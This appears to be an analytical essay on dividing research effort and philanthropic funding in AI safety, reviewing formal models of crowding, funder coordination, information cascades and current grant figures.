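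Felipe Romero objects, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), that Kitcher and Strevens assume that findings will hold up when somebody repeats the work. If the first claim of success earns nearly all the credit, a team has little reason to check it, and the field may stop looking for an answer it hasn't found. Strevens himself considers, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), several ways a programme could end up with far more researchers than it should have, even under a reward system that he thinks works well on the whole. *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016), a talk about an economic model of the same question, also reached mixed conclusions about whether the desire for credit directs effort well.

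### When everyone should work on the same thing

Sometimes the best allocation puts every team on A. In the original example, the fifth team on A would add only 1.9 percentage points to the field's chance of success, while the first team on B adds 15. Putting all five teams on A would be best only if A were at least 16 times as likely as B to be viable. That is a very large gap, but evidence sometimes supports one. In a field with only two teams, A would only need to be twice as likely.

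A deadline changes the calculation much more. If time is short and each team on a viable approach has a 10% chance of finishing instead of 50%, the fifth team on A adds 3.9 points and the first team on B adds 3. All five should then work on A, although nobody has learned anything new about either approach. Progress is so slow that four teams would probably all fail even if A is viable, so a fifth still helps. This is consistent with Kitcher's general result that dividing the work is better when the methods respond quickly to extra people, when there are many people, or when the methods are about equally promising.

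Clustering may therefore be the right allocation, but it can stop being right as the field grows. With the 10% chance, the eighth team to arrive should go to B, but no team would choose B out of self-interest until the seventeenth. A field of 16 teams would put all of them on A and succeed 48.9% of the time, whereas putting 11 on A and 5 on B would succeed 53.5% of the time. The teams could not tell from their own incentives that clustering had stopped making sense.

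Kitcher also considers a community that can either commit now to the slightly better of two rival theories or develop both until one overcomes its problems. Developing both is usually better when the evidence is close. He makes exceptions for cases where even a true theory is unlikely to overcome its problems in the time available, and for cases where acting at once is very valuable. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years could reasonably appeal to either exception.

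### Followers and mavericks

Real researchers don't know in advance how likely each approach is to succeed, so Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who learn what an approach is worth only by trying it or by seeing where others have been. The scientists move over a 101-by-101 grid. Each square is an approach, defined as a particular combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory, and its height is the significance of what the approach would reveal. Most squares have zero height, and the rest form two hills.

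Each scientist follows one of three rules. Controls ignore everyone else, continuing while the ground rises and turning around when it falls. Followers look at the neighbouring squares and move to one that is higher than their own and that somebody has already visited. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

Four hundred followers explored 17% of the valuable squares, while four hundred mavericks explored 90% in a fifth of the time. Adding ten mavericks to the four hundred followers raised the followers' share from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks both make discoveries themselves and lead stuck followers to better areas. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

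Much of this story came from errors in the program. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the code and found that followers moved to visited squares that were higher *or equally high*. On flat ground, a lone follower would step onto a new square, return to the equally high square it had just left, and repeat this forever. A different error made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground. The table gives the share of runs in which ten scientists of one type found the tops of both hills.

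| Type | Original program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% |

The runs in the two papers stopped under different rules, so comparing figures within a column is safer than comparing them across columns. In the corrected column, the followers do about as well as the mavericks, and the controls, who ignore everyone else, do better than both.

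Alexander and colleagues also counted each type's discoveries separately and found that mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable ground on their own and 21% when fifty mavericks were present. All the improvement in the mixed group came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

Alexander and colleagues also distinguish diversity in the projects people work on from diversity in how they choose projects. They simulated a "swarm" in which every scientist follows the same rule and moves away from anyone who gets too close. Two hundred swarm members explored 98% of the valuable ground in 200 steps, while two hundred mavericks explored 51%. The comparison gives the swarm an advantage, because mavericks stop when they reach a peak and swarm members keep moving. Still, a field can spread out well without mavericks if its members know what their neighbours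 are doing and avoid repeating it.

The results depend at least as much on the shape of the map as on the rule scientists follow. Imitation works well on a map with two smooth hills because the approaches next to a good one are also good. Alexander and colleagues tried other maps, where a scientist holds many beliefs or techniques at once and the value of each depends on several others. Copying a colleague's improvement made no difference to how well the group did when those values were random, but it cut the time to find good combinations by about half or more when they followed a regular pattern. Nobody knows which kind of map a real research field resembles.

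Later work has not settled the matter. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that Weisberg and Muldoon's results can be reproduced in another programming language, but any program with the same faulty rule would reproduce them. It also finds that small changes to the rules can greatly affect the results, which supports the critics. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blames implausible modelling choices and offers a different landscape on which a mix of explorers and followers does help, subject to a restriction. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, finds benefits from mixing strategies and learning from others only when the problems are hard enough.

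AI safety presumably counts as hard. But a donor who wants to fund mavericks should not cite the 2009 simulation as the reason.

### Sharing results too quickly

Crowding can happen even when nobody cares about credit and everyone reasons well from the evidence. Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, modelled researchers who choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. In each round they use whichever method they currently think is better, then update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

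Researchers learn about the new method only while somebody uses it. If its early results are unluckily bad and everyone hears about them, everyone goes back to the old method, and no new evidence can correct the mistake. When each researcher hears from only a few others, the bad news spreads slowly, so somebody is likely to be still using the new method when its results improve. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups reached the right answer more often than fully connected ones, but took longer.

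In a toy example, three teams each try a new method once. The method succeeds 60% of the time, and a team drops it if fewer than half the trials it knows of succeed. If the teams keep their results to themselves, each drops the method with probability 40%, and all three drop it with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. If they share results, they all drop it whenever two or more of the three trials fail, which happens 35.2% of the time. Sharing makes each team slightly less likely to drop a good method, but because all the teams now reach the same decision, the chance that the whole field abandons it rises more than fivefold.

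Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, uses the history of stomach ulcers as an illustration. In the 1950s a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers settled on excess acid as the cause. Three decades later, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right for most ulcers. In Zollman's simulations, strong initial opinions can have the same effect as poor communication, because researchers who hold them keep testing an unpopular method for longer even when they hear every result. A group with both strong initial opinions and poor communication does worse, because its members keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the question.

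These results hold only in a narrow range of settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tests Zollman's model under many other settings and finds that less communication helps only when learning is hard, that is, when there are few researchers, little data in each round, and methods that differ only slightly in quality. In other settings, well-connected groups are about as accurate as less connected ones and reach their conclusions sooner. The toy case above falls in the difficult range, with three teams and one trial each. With a thousand trials per team, pooling results would do no harm.

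Even where the effect is real, hiding results would be an odd way to use it, because teams that don't know about each other's work also duplicate it. A field could publish everything and still gather more evidence on an approach after the first disappointing results by paying a few people to stay with it.

### Races into the most rewarding areas

In the models so far, researchers choose among several approaches to one problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model how firms choose among many problems of differing value when whoever solves a problem collects the reward. They find that competition sends too many researchers to the most valuable problems, even when private rewards match the value to society.

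The five-team example illustrates part of the reason. Someone who enters a popular area counts their whole chance of winning as a gain, although much of it comes from lowering other people's chances. If success with A earns twice the credit of success with B, all five teams choose A. Each then expects 23% of the credit for success with B, while a team that switched to B would expect 15%. Even if success with A really is worth twice as much, the best plan puts only three or four teams on A.

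In Hopenhayn and Squintani's dynamic model, researchers who finish one problem move to another, so a rush into the best area today affects which problems remain for everyone later. Competing firms solve the good problems too soon and leave a poorer stock of open problems than a planner would. They also keep entering the attractive areas until a newcomer would do no better there than in the unattractive ones, so competition eliminates most of the advantage of having good problems.

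The part of this argument about crowding applies to AI safety better than the part about timing. Rewards in AI safety vary between areas, since some kinds of work lead to well-paid jobs or quick publications. But if a deadline is coming, everyone should want the most important problem solved early, not worry that it will be solved "too soon". A good stock of problems for later years is worth little if the later years are the dangerous ones. The model also assumes that firms know what each solution is worth, as a company may know the value of a drug, whereas safety researchers disagree about how much each solution is worth.

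### Which assumptions fit AI safety

The assumption that there are **few teams** looks right for most of the field. Many of the agendas on Arb Research's map are small, so adding or losing one team can matter as much as it does in the five-team example. The everyday tuning of chatbots, which employs hundreds of people, is more like the fifty-team example, where extra people on the favourite approach waste their time but barely change the chance of success. This comparison understates the waste if those people could have revived a neglected agenda.

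Short deadlines for AI safety research are plausible, though researchers disagree about how short. They favour concentrating on approaches that can work in time and sharing results quickly, since a community that works slowly but accurately may find the right answer too late to use it. They also make Kitcher's assumption that researchers can switch approaches freely less realistic, because a team that needs a year to learn new methods can't easily leave a crowded approach. But the most popular approach isn't necessarily the one that can work in time. If the leading agenda would take ten years and a minor one would take two, a short deadline is a reason to move to the minor one.

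**Weak feedback** is the feature of safety research that the credit models fit worst. Kitcher's chemists know when they have the right structure, and Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists always learn a square's true value when they visit it. In safety research, a training method that makes today's model behave well may fail on a more capable model that behaves well only while somebody is watching. Alexander and colleagues point out that mistaken evaluations could hurt mavericks in particular, who would keep avoiding a good approach that somebody had wrongly marked as worthless. Zollman's model fits best because it handles noisy evidence, but it is still too optimistic. Its researchers can always learn the truth by running enough trials, while trials on present AI systems may never settle how a method will work on future ones.

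**Credit from peers and funders** exists in AI safety, but it may not discourage crowding as it does in Kitcher's model. There, credit arrives after success, and a crowded approach is unattractive because more people share the credit. A safety team depends on grants, salaries, citations and invitations that it gets long before anyone knows whether its approach works. Some of these increase as an agenda becomes more popular, because there are more people to cite a paper, review it favourably and hire its authors. If funders paid each team in proportion to the chance that its approach is viable, and ignored how many others were already working on it, all five teams in the example would choose A, and the field would be back at 58.1%.

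By the same arithmetic, a funder could keep the field at three and two by giving slightly more than 25% extra credit for success with B, because the team that wanted to leave B would then stay. *The credit incentive to be a maverick* warns that steering researchers towards a desired mixture through rewards is harder than it seems, even in theory. In practice, the funder would also have to know the odds of success for A and B, and how many teams were actually working on each.

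## Formal models of funders and donors

A funder that pays for all five teams in that example can end the crowding by offering three grants for approach A and two for approach B, which gives the field its best possible chance of success, 75%. Five funders with one grant each could do much worse. If none of them knows what the others are funding, each will back the approach more likely to succeed, and all five teams will work on A.

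### One funder for the whole field

A single large funder can also avoid paying twice. If two laboratories ask for money to build the same collection of conversations, a funder with both proposals on the desk can pay for one and ask them to share it. (This assumes that both laboratories apply, and that whoever reads the later proposal remembers the earlier one.)

The drawback is that the funder's mistakes affect the whole field. Suppose the funder thinks B has a 3% chance of being viable, but the true figure is 30%. By the funder's estimate, a fifth team on A adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of success and a first team on B adds only 1.5, so all five grants go to A. The field's true chance of success falls to 58.1%. Since nobody is working on B, the funder will never see results from B that could correct its estimate. If a donor who disagreed controlled one of the five grants and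 gave it to B, the chance would be 71.25%.

Funders can also change a field's balance of research without changing anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner argue that when medical researchers use a variety of methods and advance on merit, a company can bias the whole community by choosing whom to fund, without corrupting any researcher. In a field of ten equally large groups, five on interpretability and five on theory, a donor who pays for the interpretability groups to double in size raises interpretability's share of the researchers from half to two thirds.

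Holman and Bruner add that independent funding meant to reduce the bias can make it worse unless it comes with restrictions. In the example, this could happen if a new donor with no preference between the agendas chose groups by how much they had published, because the enlarged groups would have published the most.

### Peer review against a lottery

Even a funder with no favourite agenda has to guess how projects will turn out. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, added a central funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model, where each square represents a possible project and its height represents the importance of the result. The map is 100 by 100 squares, with 100 hills and 50 scientists. Each scientist holds a grant for two to seven years, finishes the project and then applies to move to the best neighbouring square. Newcomers apply from random squares. About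 one in five applicants gets a grant, and the simulation covers 50 years.

Avin compared several ways of choosing:

- An all-knowing funder picks the highest squares. No real funder could do this, and Avin included it only as a benchmark.
- Peer reviewers also pick the highest squares, but only within two steps of a project that somebody has already started, because they can't judge anything stranger.
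- A lottery picks applicants at random.
- A closed club keeps renewing the original scientists' grants and never admits anyone else.
- Under "triage", half the money follows the peer reviewers' choices and a lottery distributes the rest among projects that the reviewers can't judge.

The map changes as the scientists work. When a scientist finishes a project, the height of its square drops to zero, because nobody can make the same discovery twice. In some experiments, a major discovery also lowers the squares around it and raises a new hill in a random place.

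On large maps, the lottery did much better than peer review. When all the changes to the map were in operation, it did about as well as the all-knowing funder, who knew each project's value on the day of the grant but not its value on completion. The peer reviewers and the closed club renewed many grants and gained relatively little from them. Avin attributes the difference to newcomers, who have no past investments to protect and so are more likely to work on something neglected.

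The result depends on how far the reviewers can see. On a map of 150 by 150 squares, the lottery beat reviewers who could see two or three steps, while triage kept an advantage even when the reviewers could see four or five. Avin defends the two-step limit with evidence from Boudreau and colleagues, who found that the scores of real proposals dropped sharply once more than 70% of their key terms were new.

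The lottery succeeds in large part because newcomers appear at random points on the map, so drawing lots among them explores it automatically. Avin admits that this is unrealistic, since training and social networks affect what people propose. If most applicants propose work on interpretability, most of the lottery's winners will work on it too. The model also assumes that scientists are equally able and that the funder waits for applications, whereas Coefficient Giving's staff go looking for projects. Avin averaged the main comparisons over only five runs for each rule.

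Since every version has one central funder, the simulation can't show whether several funders would do better. It suggests that a field with a single funder can still explore widely if some money goes to projects that reviewers don't know how to judge. Several research funders already use partial lotteries, mostly by drawing at random among proposals above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that such a draw can fund a weak proposal over one that is clearly stronger. Triage is less open to this objection because it uses a lottery only for proposals that reviewers don't know how to judge.

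### How several funders' errors combine

Avin's map includes worthless projects but no harmful ones. A safety funder could do harm by paying for, for example, a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards. Suppose that a funder rejects 30% of good projects and accepts 30% of harmful ones. If there is only one funder, those are also the field's error rates.

Suppose three such funders judge projects independently, and each can pay a project's full cost. A good project goes unfunded only if all three reject it, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If all three rely on the same adviser's judgement, a good project still goes unfunded 30% of the time, even though the grant records list three funders. If they follow the adviser on half of all projects and judge the other half independently, the figure is 16.4%.

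Independence is a disadvantage when a project is harmful, because it makes funding more likely. All three funders reject a harmful project 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, so at least one funds it 65.7% of the time. With the shared adviser, it is funded only 30% of the time.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, showed that this trade-off is general. Organisations in which one approval is enough accept more bad projects, and organisations in which everybody must approve reject more good ones. They also give the formula for a committee of n people that needs at least k approvals, where each member approves with probability p:

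P(accept) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

Separate funders rarely vote on projects, but the size of their budgets can have the same effect as requiring several votes. If a project costs $1 million and each funder has $500,000 for it, the project needs support from two of them.

| Three funders, project costing $1m | Approvals needed | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
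|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, $1m each | 1 | 97.3% | 65.7% |
| Independent, $500,000 each | 2 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| Independent, $400,000 each | 3 | 34.3% | 2.7% |
| One shared adviser | 1 judgement | 70% | 30% |

Adding small funders doesn't necessarily help an unusual project. Three donors with $400,000 each are worse for it than one donor with $1 million if it needs money from all three, because any one of them can then stop it by refusing.

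Which row is best depends on the ratio of the total good the good proposals would do to the total damage the harmful ones would do. With these error rates, one approval should be enough if that ratio is above 7/3, all three funders should have to agree if it is below 3/7, and two approvals are best in between. Requiring two approvals from three independent funders does better here than the shared adviser at any ratio, because it funds more good projects and fewer harmful ones.

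Sah and Stiglitz also show that combining the two structures can reduce both errors. Suppose there are three independent funds, each with two independent reviewers who must both approve a project before the fund pays for it. The chance that at least one fund supports a good project is 1 − (1 − 0.7²)³, or 87%, and for a harmful project it is 25%. Both are better than a single reviewer's 70% and 30%. The drawback is that each proposal may need six reviews, and donor attention is scarce. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that with enough reviewers in the right arrangement, only the resources needed for reviewing prevent perfect decisions. That conclusion requires the reviewers' errors to be independent, which is unlikely if the reviewers went to the same workshops.

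### The unilateralist's curse

The 65.7% is an example of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, and each acts whenever they honestly think it would do good, the group will act too often. With N independent funders who each have a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one will fund it is:

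1 − (1 − p)^N

If each funder independently has a 30% chance of backing a project that isn't worth funding, the chance that at least one does is 51% with two funders and 97% with ten. This can happen even if no funder is selfish or biased. A larger group's average estimate of a project's value tends to be closer to the truth, but a project needs only one backer, so the highest estimate determines whether it gets funded. That estimate tends to be further above the truth in larger groups. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many people could have done before him.

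The curse is strongest for projects that are only mildly harmful. Suppose that funders' estimates of a project's value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single funder mistakes the project for a good one 16% of the time, and at least one of four does so about half the time. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of the four makes this mistake is about 0.5%.

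Funders can reduce the group's bias towards acting by talking to each other first, or by each setting a higher bar for projects. In a version of the model where projects are good as often as bad, a lone funder should accept anything with an estimated value above 0, while each of two funders should require 0.54 and each of four should require 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that the group could also let one member decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest. This removes the bias but leaves the group exposed to that person's errors. These are roughly the arguments for and against having a single large funder.

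*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes this argument, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The model also fits grants less well than it fits releasing rabbits, because a donor can pay for two months of work, look at the results and stop. Most safety projects that go wrong probably just waste money, in which case missing a good project does more damage than funding a bad one. The curse therefore gives funders good reason to consult each other about projects that could do real harm, but it is a poor argument for letting one funder decide everything.

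### Where a displaced donation goes

Independent donors add variety only if the projects they choose end up with more money as a result. Suppose a project needs $1 million and a large funder will pay whatever other donors don't. The large funder pays the full $1 million if no one else gives, and $900,000 if a small donor gives $100,000. The project gets $1 million either way, and the small donor's gift leaves the large funder with $100,000 to spend on something else.

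Displacement, or funging, occurs when a small donor funds a project that a large funder would otherwise have supported, so the donation in effect pays for the large funder's next choice. A donor might choose a theory project because she thinks the large funder spends too much on interpretability. If the large funder's next choice is an interpretability project, she has paid for more interpretability. To change the field's direction, she would have to find a project that the large funder would not have supported.

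Displacement isn't always bad, since a donor who trusts the large funder may be happy to pay for its next choice. It is incomplete if the large funder doesn't know about the gift, has already fixed its grants or was never going to fill the whole gap.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advised Good Ventures, faced the problem in 2014. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* explains that Good Ventures could have waited until the end of the year and topped up each recommended charity to its exact target. Other donors' choices among those charities would then have had almost no effect on how much each one received. Instead, Good Ventures announced its grants before the main giving season.

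A harder case involved SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million. One donor, who preferred a maximum of $8.3 million, told GiveWell in confidence about a planned gift of $1 million. If GiveWell had cut its own recommendations to match, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had said nothing and given at the last minute, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, so half the gift added to SCI's funding. SCI would still have received $500,000 more if the donor had stayed silent, which shows how hard it is to reward donors for disclosing their plans.

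In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali, an economist, warned that full displacement would discourage donors, although they might take a couple of years to notice that their gifts didn't matter. Under GiveWell's alternative, "splitting", the large funder would pay what it considered its fair share and leave the rest to others. Ali and GiveWell also discussed a mixture of the two. The table applies one version of each rule to the $1 million project and assumes that nobody else gives.

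| Large funder's rule | Total without the $100,000 | Total with it | Extra for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap is left | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Pay half, wait, then fill half of the remaining gap | $750,000 | $800,000 | $50,000 |
| Pay half and stop | $500,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |

The rule that gives the small donor the most influence also leaves the project with the largest funding gap. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that splitting treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything wrong, and ignores how much larger Good Ventures is than those donors. This seems right where small donors could never cover their half, since a safety laboratory that needs $1 million would be left without enough money.

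### Two donors who each wait for the other

The large funder in the last example always paid in the end, but if both donors can adjust, the project may get nothing. GiveWell describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each fund the same project alone. If either learns that the other will pay, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. *Philanthropic coordination* adds that each may even give to a second choice immediately, assuming the other will fund the project they both like best.

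For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have $1 million and their shared favourite needs exactly that much. Both value it at 10, and a second million for it would add nothing. Each also has a second choice, which they value at 6 and the other values at 2.

| | Bob funds the favourite | Bob funds his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice funds the favourite** | Alice 10, Bob 10 | Alice 12, Bob 16 |
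| **Alice funds her second choice** | Alice 16, Bob 12 | Alice 8, Bob 8 |

Alice would rather fund the favourite herself than see it get nothing (12 against 8), but she would much rather Bob paid for it (16). If neither knows what the other will do, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to fund the favourite with a probability of 40%. This uncertainty can therefore cause both neglect and duplication, with a 36% chance (0.6²) that neither funds the favourite and a 16% chance that both do, which wastes $1 million.

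On average, that pattern is worth 11.2 to each donor. If they agreed to pay half the favourite's budget each and put the rest into their second choices, each would get 14, assuming that half the money does half the good. GiveWell also considers splitting the cost the ideal solution. In a comment on GiveWell's post, Michelle Hutchinson proposed that the donors should also pool what they know and look for the best second project together. That would be better still if they have similar values, although they would then be close to being a single funder.

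### Copying an informed donor

Donors with little time often look at what better-informed donors have supported. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can go wrong even when everybody reasons correctly. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and several donors consider it one after another. Each studies it privately and reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time. Each can see whether earlier donors gave money, but not what they found.

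Carol goes first and follows her own conclusion. Dan goes next and does the same as Carol if his conclusion agrees with her choice. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose they both give. Erin now knows that Carol liked the project and that Dan probably did. This outweighs any doubts of her own, so she gives either way. Frank therefore learns nothing new from her gift. He is in the same position as Erin was, so he gives too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. Two refusals at the start would cause a cascade of refusals in the same way.

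The chance that the donors end up in the wrong cascade is:

(2 − p)(1 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

If each donor's private conclusion has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7), donors who see only earlier donors' choices will settle on the wrong option about 25% of the time, and adding a thousand more donors would not change that. If eleven donors instead compared their private conclusions and went with the majority, they would be wrong 8% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) draws the same contrast. People eventually settle on the right choice when they can see each other's private evidence, but they may all settle on the wrong one when they see only each other's actions.

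A group can do worse with a slightly better-informed leader, because the others copy her instead of using their own evidence. If Carol is right 71% of the time and everyone else 70%, Dan and all the later donors should copy her, so they are all wrong 29% of the time. If Carol is right only 69% of the time, Dan trusts his own conclusion over hers. Later donors can then learn from his choice as well as hers, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 20%.

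The same thing happens when donors share an adviser. Suppose ten donors have supported a laboratory that started with even odds of being good. If each donor judged it independently, with the error rates used above, the odds are now more than 4,700 to 1 in its favour. If all ten followed one adviser, the odds are 7 to 3. An eleventh donor who sees only the list of supporters can't tell which happened, and is likely to count a shared adviser's opinion ten times.

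Copying can still be sensible. A donor who has one evening to read about a project might judge it correctly 55% of the time, and should prefer the judgment of an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Whether copying is better for the field depends on which mistake the donors most want to avoid. If three such donors judged independently, they would all reject a good project only 9% of the time, compared with 30% if they copied the adviser. But at least one of them would fund a harmful project 83% of the time, compared with 30% if they copied. Copying is therefore more reasonable for projects that could do damage than for those where the worst outcome is a wasted grant.

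Donors can also learn from other funders' refusals. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund warns that if a project is well known in the community but has no money, other funders have quite likely considered and rejected it, sometimes for reasons they can't share. Suppose half of all projects are good, and one refusal lowers the chance that a project is good to 30%. Three independent refusals would lower it to 7%, but three refusals based on one adviser's judgement would leave it at 30%. Before giving up on a project, a donor should therefore ask how many people assessed it independently.

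Copying makes least sense for donors who know something the adviser doesn't, perhaps because they have worked with the team. Even then, they can defer on the grant and still say what they think, an approach Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Publishing the disagreement is worthwhile because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show, a long cascade of copying can break when people learn one new public fact, even one slightly less informative than a single donor's private conclusion.

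## Grant records: who gives the money and what it buys

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the known philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, and the other funders whose figures are public gave about $154 million in total. This matters to donors who copy other donors, because the gifts they copy may reflect very few separate judgements.

### The main funders

The figures below come from funders' public statements and grant lists, with guesses where those sources are incomplete. They cover AI safety broadly, including policy work and training as well as research.

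| Funder | 2026, expected | 2025 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | $400m | Public grants in 2025; a forecast for 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350m | $60m | Mostly gifts by donors it advises; 2026 is double the first half-year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | $0 | A guess at the AI part of a $1bn budget |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100m | $30m | Its own grants; 2026 is its stated plan |
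| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30m | $35m | The middle of a $20–40m plan for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $20m | $0 | A new fund's first rounds |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20m | $10m | Its academic AI safety programme |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10m | $10m | $30m raised over three years, averaged |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | Grants on its public platform |
| BlueDot Impact | $4m | $0 | Small, fast grants |
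| Long-Term Future Fund | $3m | $3m | A rough guess for both years |

The totals include some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Removing this overlap would barely change the totals.

If each row of the table counts as one funder, the HHI is 0.54 for 2025 and 0.37 for 2026, and the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 2.7. Philanthropic funding therefore looks less concentrated in 2026, even though Coefficient Giving expects to give two and a half times as much as in 2025. That drop in concentration depends on the two least certain figures in the table, those for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the effective number for 2026 is 2.1, and without either funder it is 1.4.

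Adding government grants changes little. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had just over £27 million (about $36 million) for some 60 projects in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That figure understates what the British government spends because it leaves out the institute's own researchers, though it also includes £5.6 million from OpenAI.

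Including company spending changes the results a great deal, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend. Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 full-time staff on everyday alignment work allows a rough guess. If each costs $1 million a year in salary and computing power, companies spend $500 million a year. The table divides that sum equally among four companies, and then doubles it.

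| What is counted | Total | Coefficient Giving's share | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $554m | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Philanthropy, 2026 | $1,793m | 56% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| The same, plus the Alignment Project | $1,829m | 55% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| The same, plus $500m from companies | $2,329m | 43% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| The same, with $1bn from companies | $2,829m | 35% | 0.18 | 5.5 |

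The last two rows are only as reliable as the invented cost per head they use. They also include company payroll, which a nonprofit laboratory seeking a grant can't apply for. Such a laboratory has the equivalent of one to three funders to choose from.

People who need small grants have more funders to choose from than people who need large ones. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient Giving made 226, although Coefficient Giving's were worth about 70 times as much on average. Among the four funders that have published a count of their grants, the effective number of funders is 1.3 by dollars and 2.9 by grants. A newcomer who wants $25,000 for a summer project can apply to several funders whose grants are too small to cover a laboratory's payroll.

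Funders also differ in how much money each staff member handles. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, or $14 million of expected 2026 giving per person. The OpenAI Foundation has two, which would mean $125 million per person. To give that much, the foundation would have to hire quickly, make very large grants, or rely on someone else's research. Relying on someone else's research would make its money less independent than it appears in the table.

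### What Coefficient Giving says about its own share

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. Its one example is that it was slow to act on its view that more capable AI systems had made technical safety work more valuable, and by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

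The example supports the case for a second funder, but the Tactical Opportunities Fund is small. It raises about $10 million a year, a fortieth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, so it could keep a few groups going but could not make up for the larger funder's hesitation.

Coefficient Giving wrote all this to attract donors, so its claim that it can offer them projects 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants deserves some caution. Part of the reasoning is sound, though. Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff like, including certain conservative policy groups, and other donors can still fund them. Many grantees also want most of their money to come from sources other than Good Ventures. If a laboratory lets Good Ventures supply no more than half its budget, a new gift of $100,000 allows it to accept another $100,000 from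 Good Ventures, so the gift increases Good Ventures' contribution instead of displacing it.

Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 individual donors who give substantial amounts to AI safety. These donors add sources of funding, but how much independent judgement they add about what to fund depends on how often they turn down the advice.

### What the money bought in 2024

Coefficient Giving sorts its AI safety grants into three groups. Some fund work that makes AI capabilities and risks more visible, such as Cybench, a test of hacking ability that developers and governments run on new models. Some pay for safeguards, such as Redwood Research's work on keeping an AI system safe even when it tries to get around its controls. The rest train people, for example through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The funder picked these examples because they went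 well, and they don't show how its grants are divided among the three groups.

In 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to find how the money was divided. The author, who describes the analysis as a few hours of work, downloaded the public grant list, kept everything filed under risks from advanced AI, and separated out the policy grants. The author then gave each remaining grant a label such as evaluations, interpretability or field building, usually based on its name alone.

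By this count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical grants so far that year, and 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The remaining 32% went to interpretability, robustness, forecasting, field building and everything else.

That share alone contributes 0.46 to the HHI, so the effective number of agendas can't exceed 2.2, no matter how the remaining money was divided.

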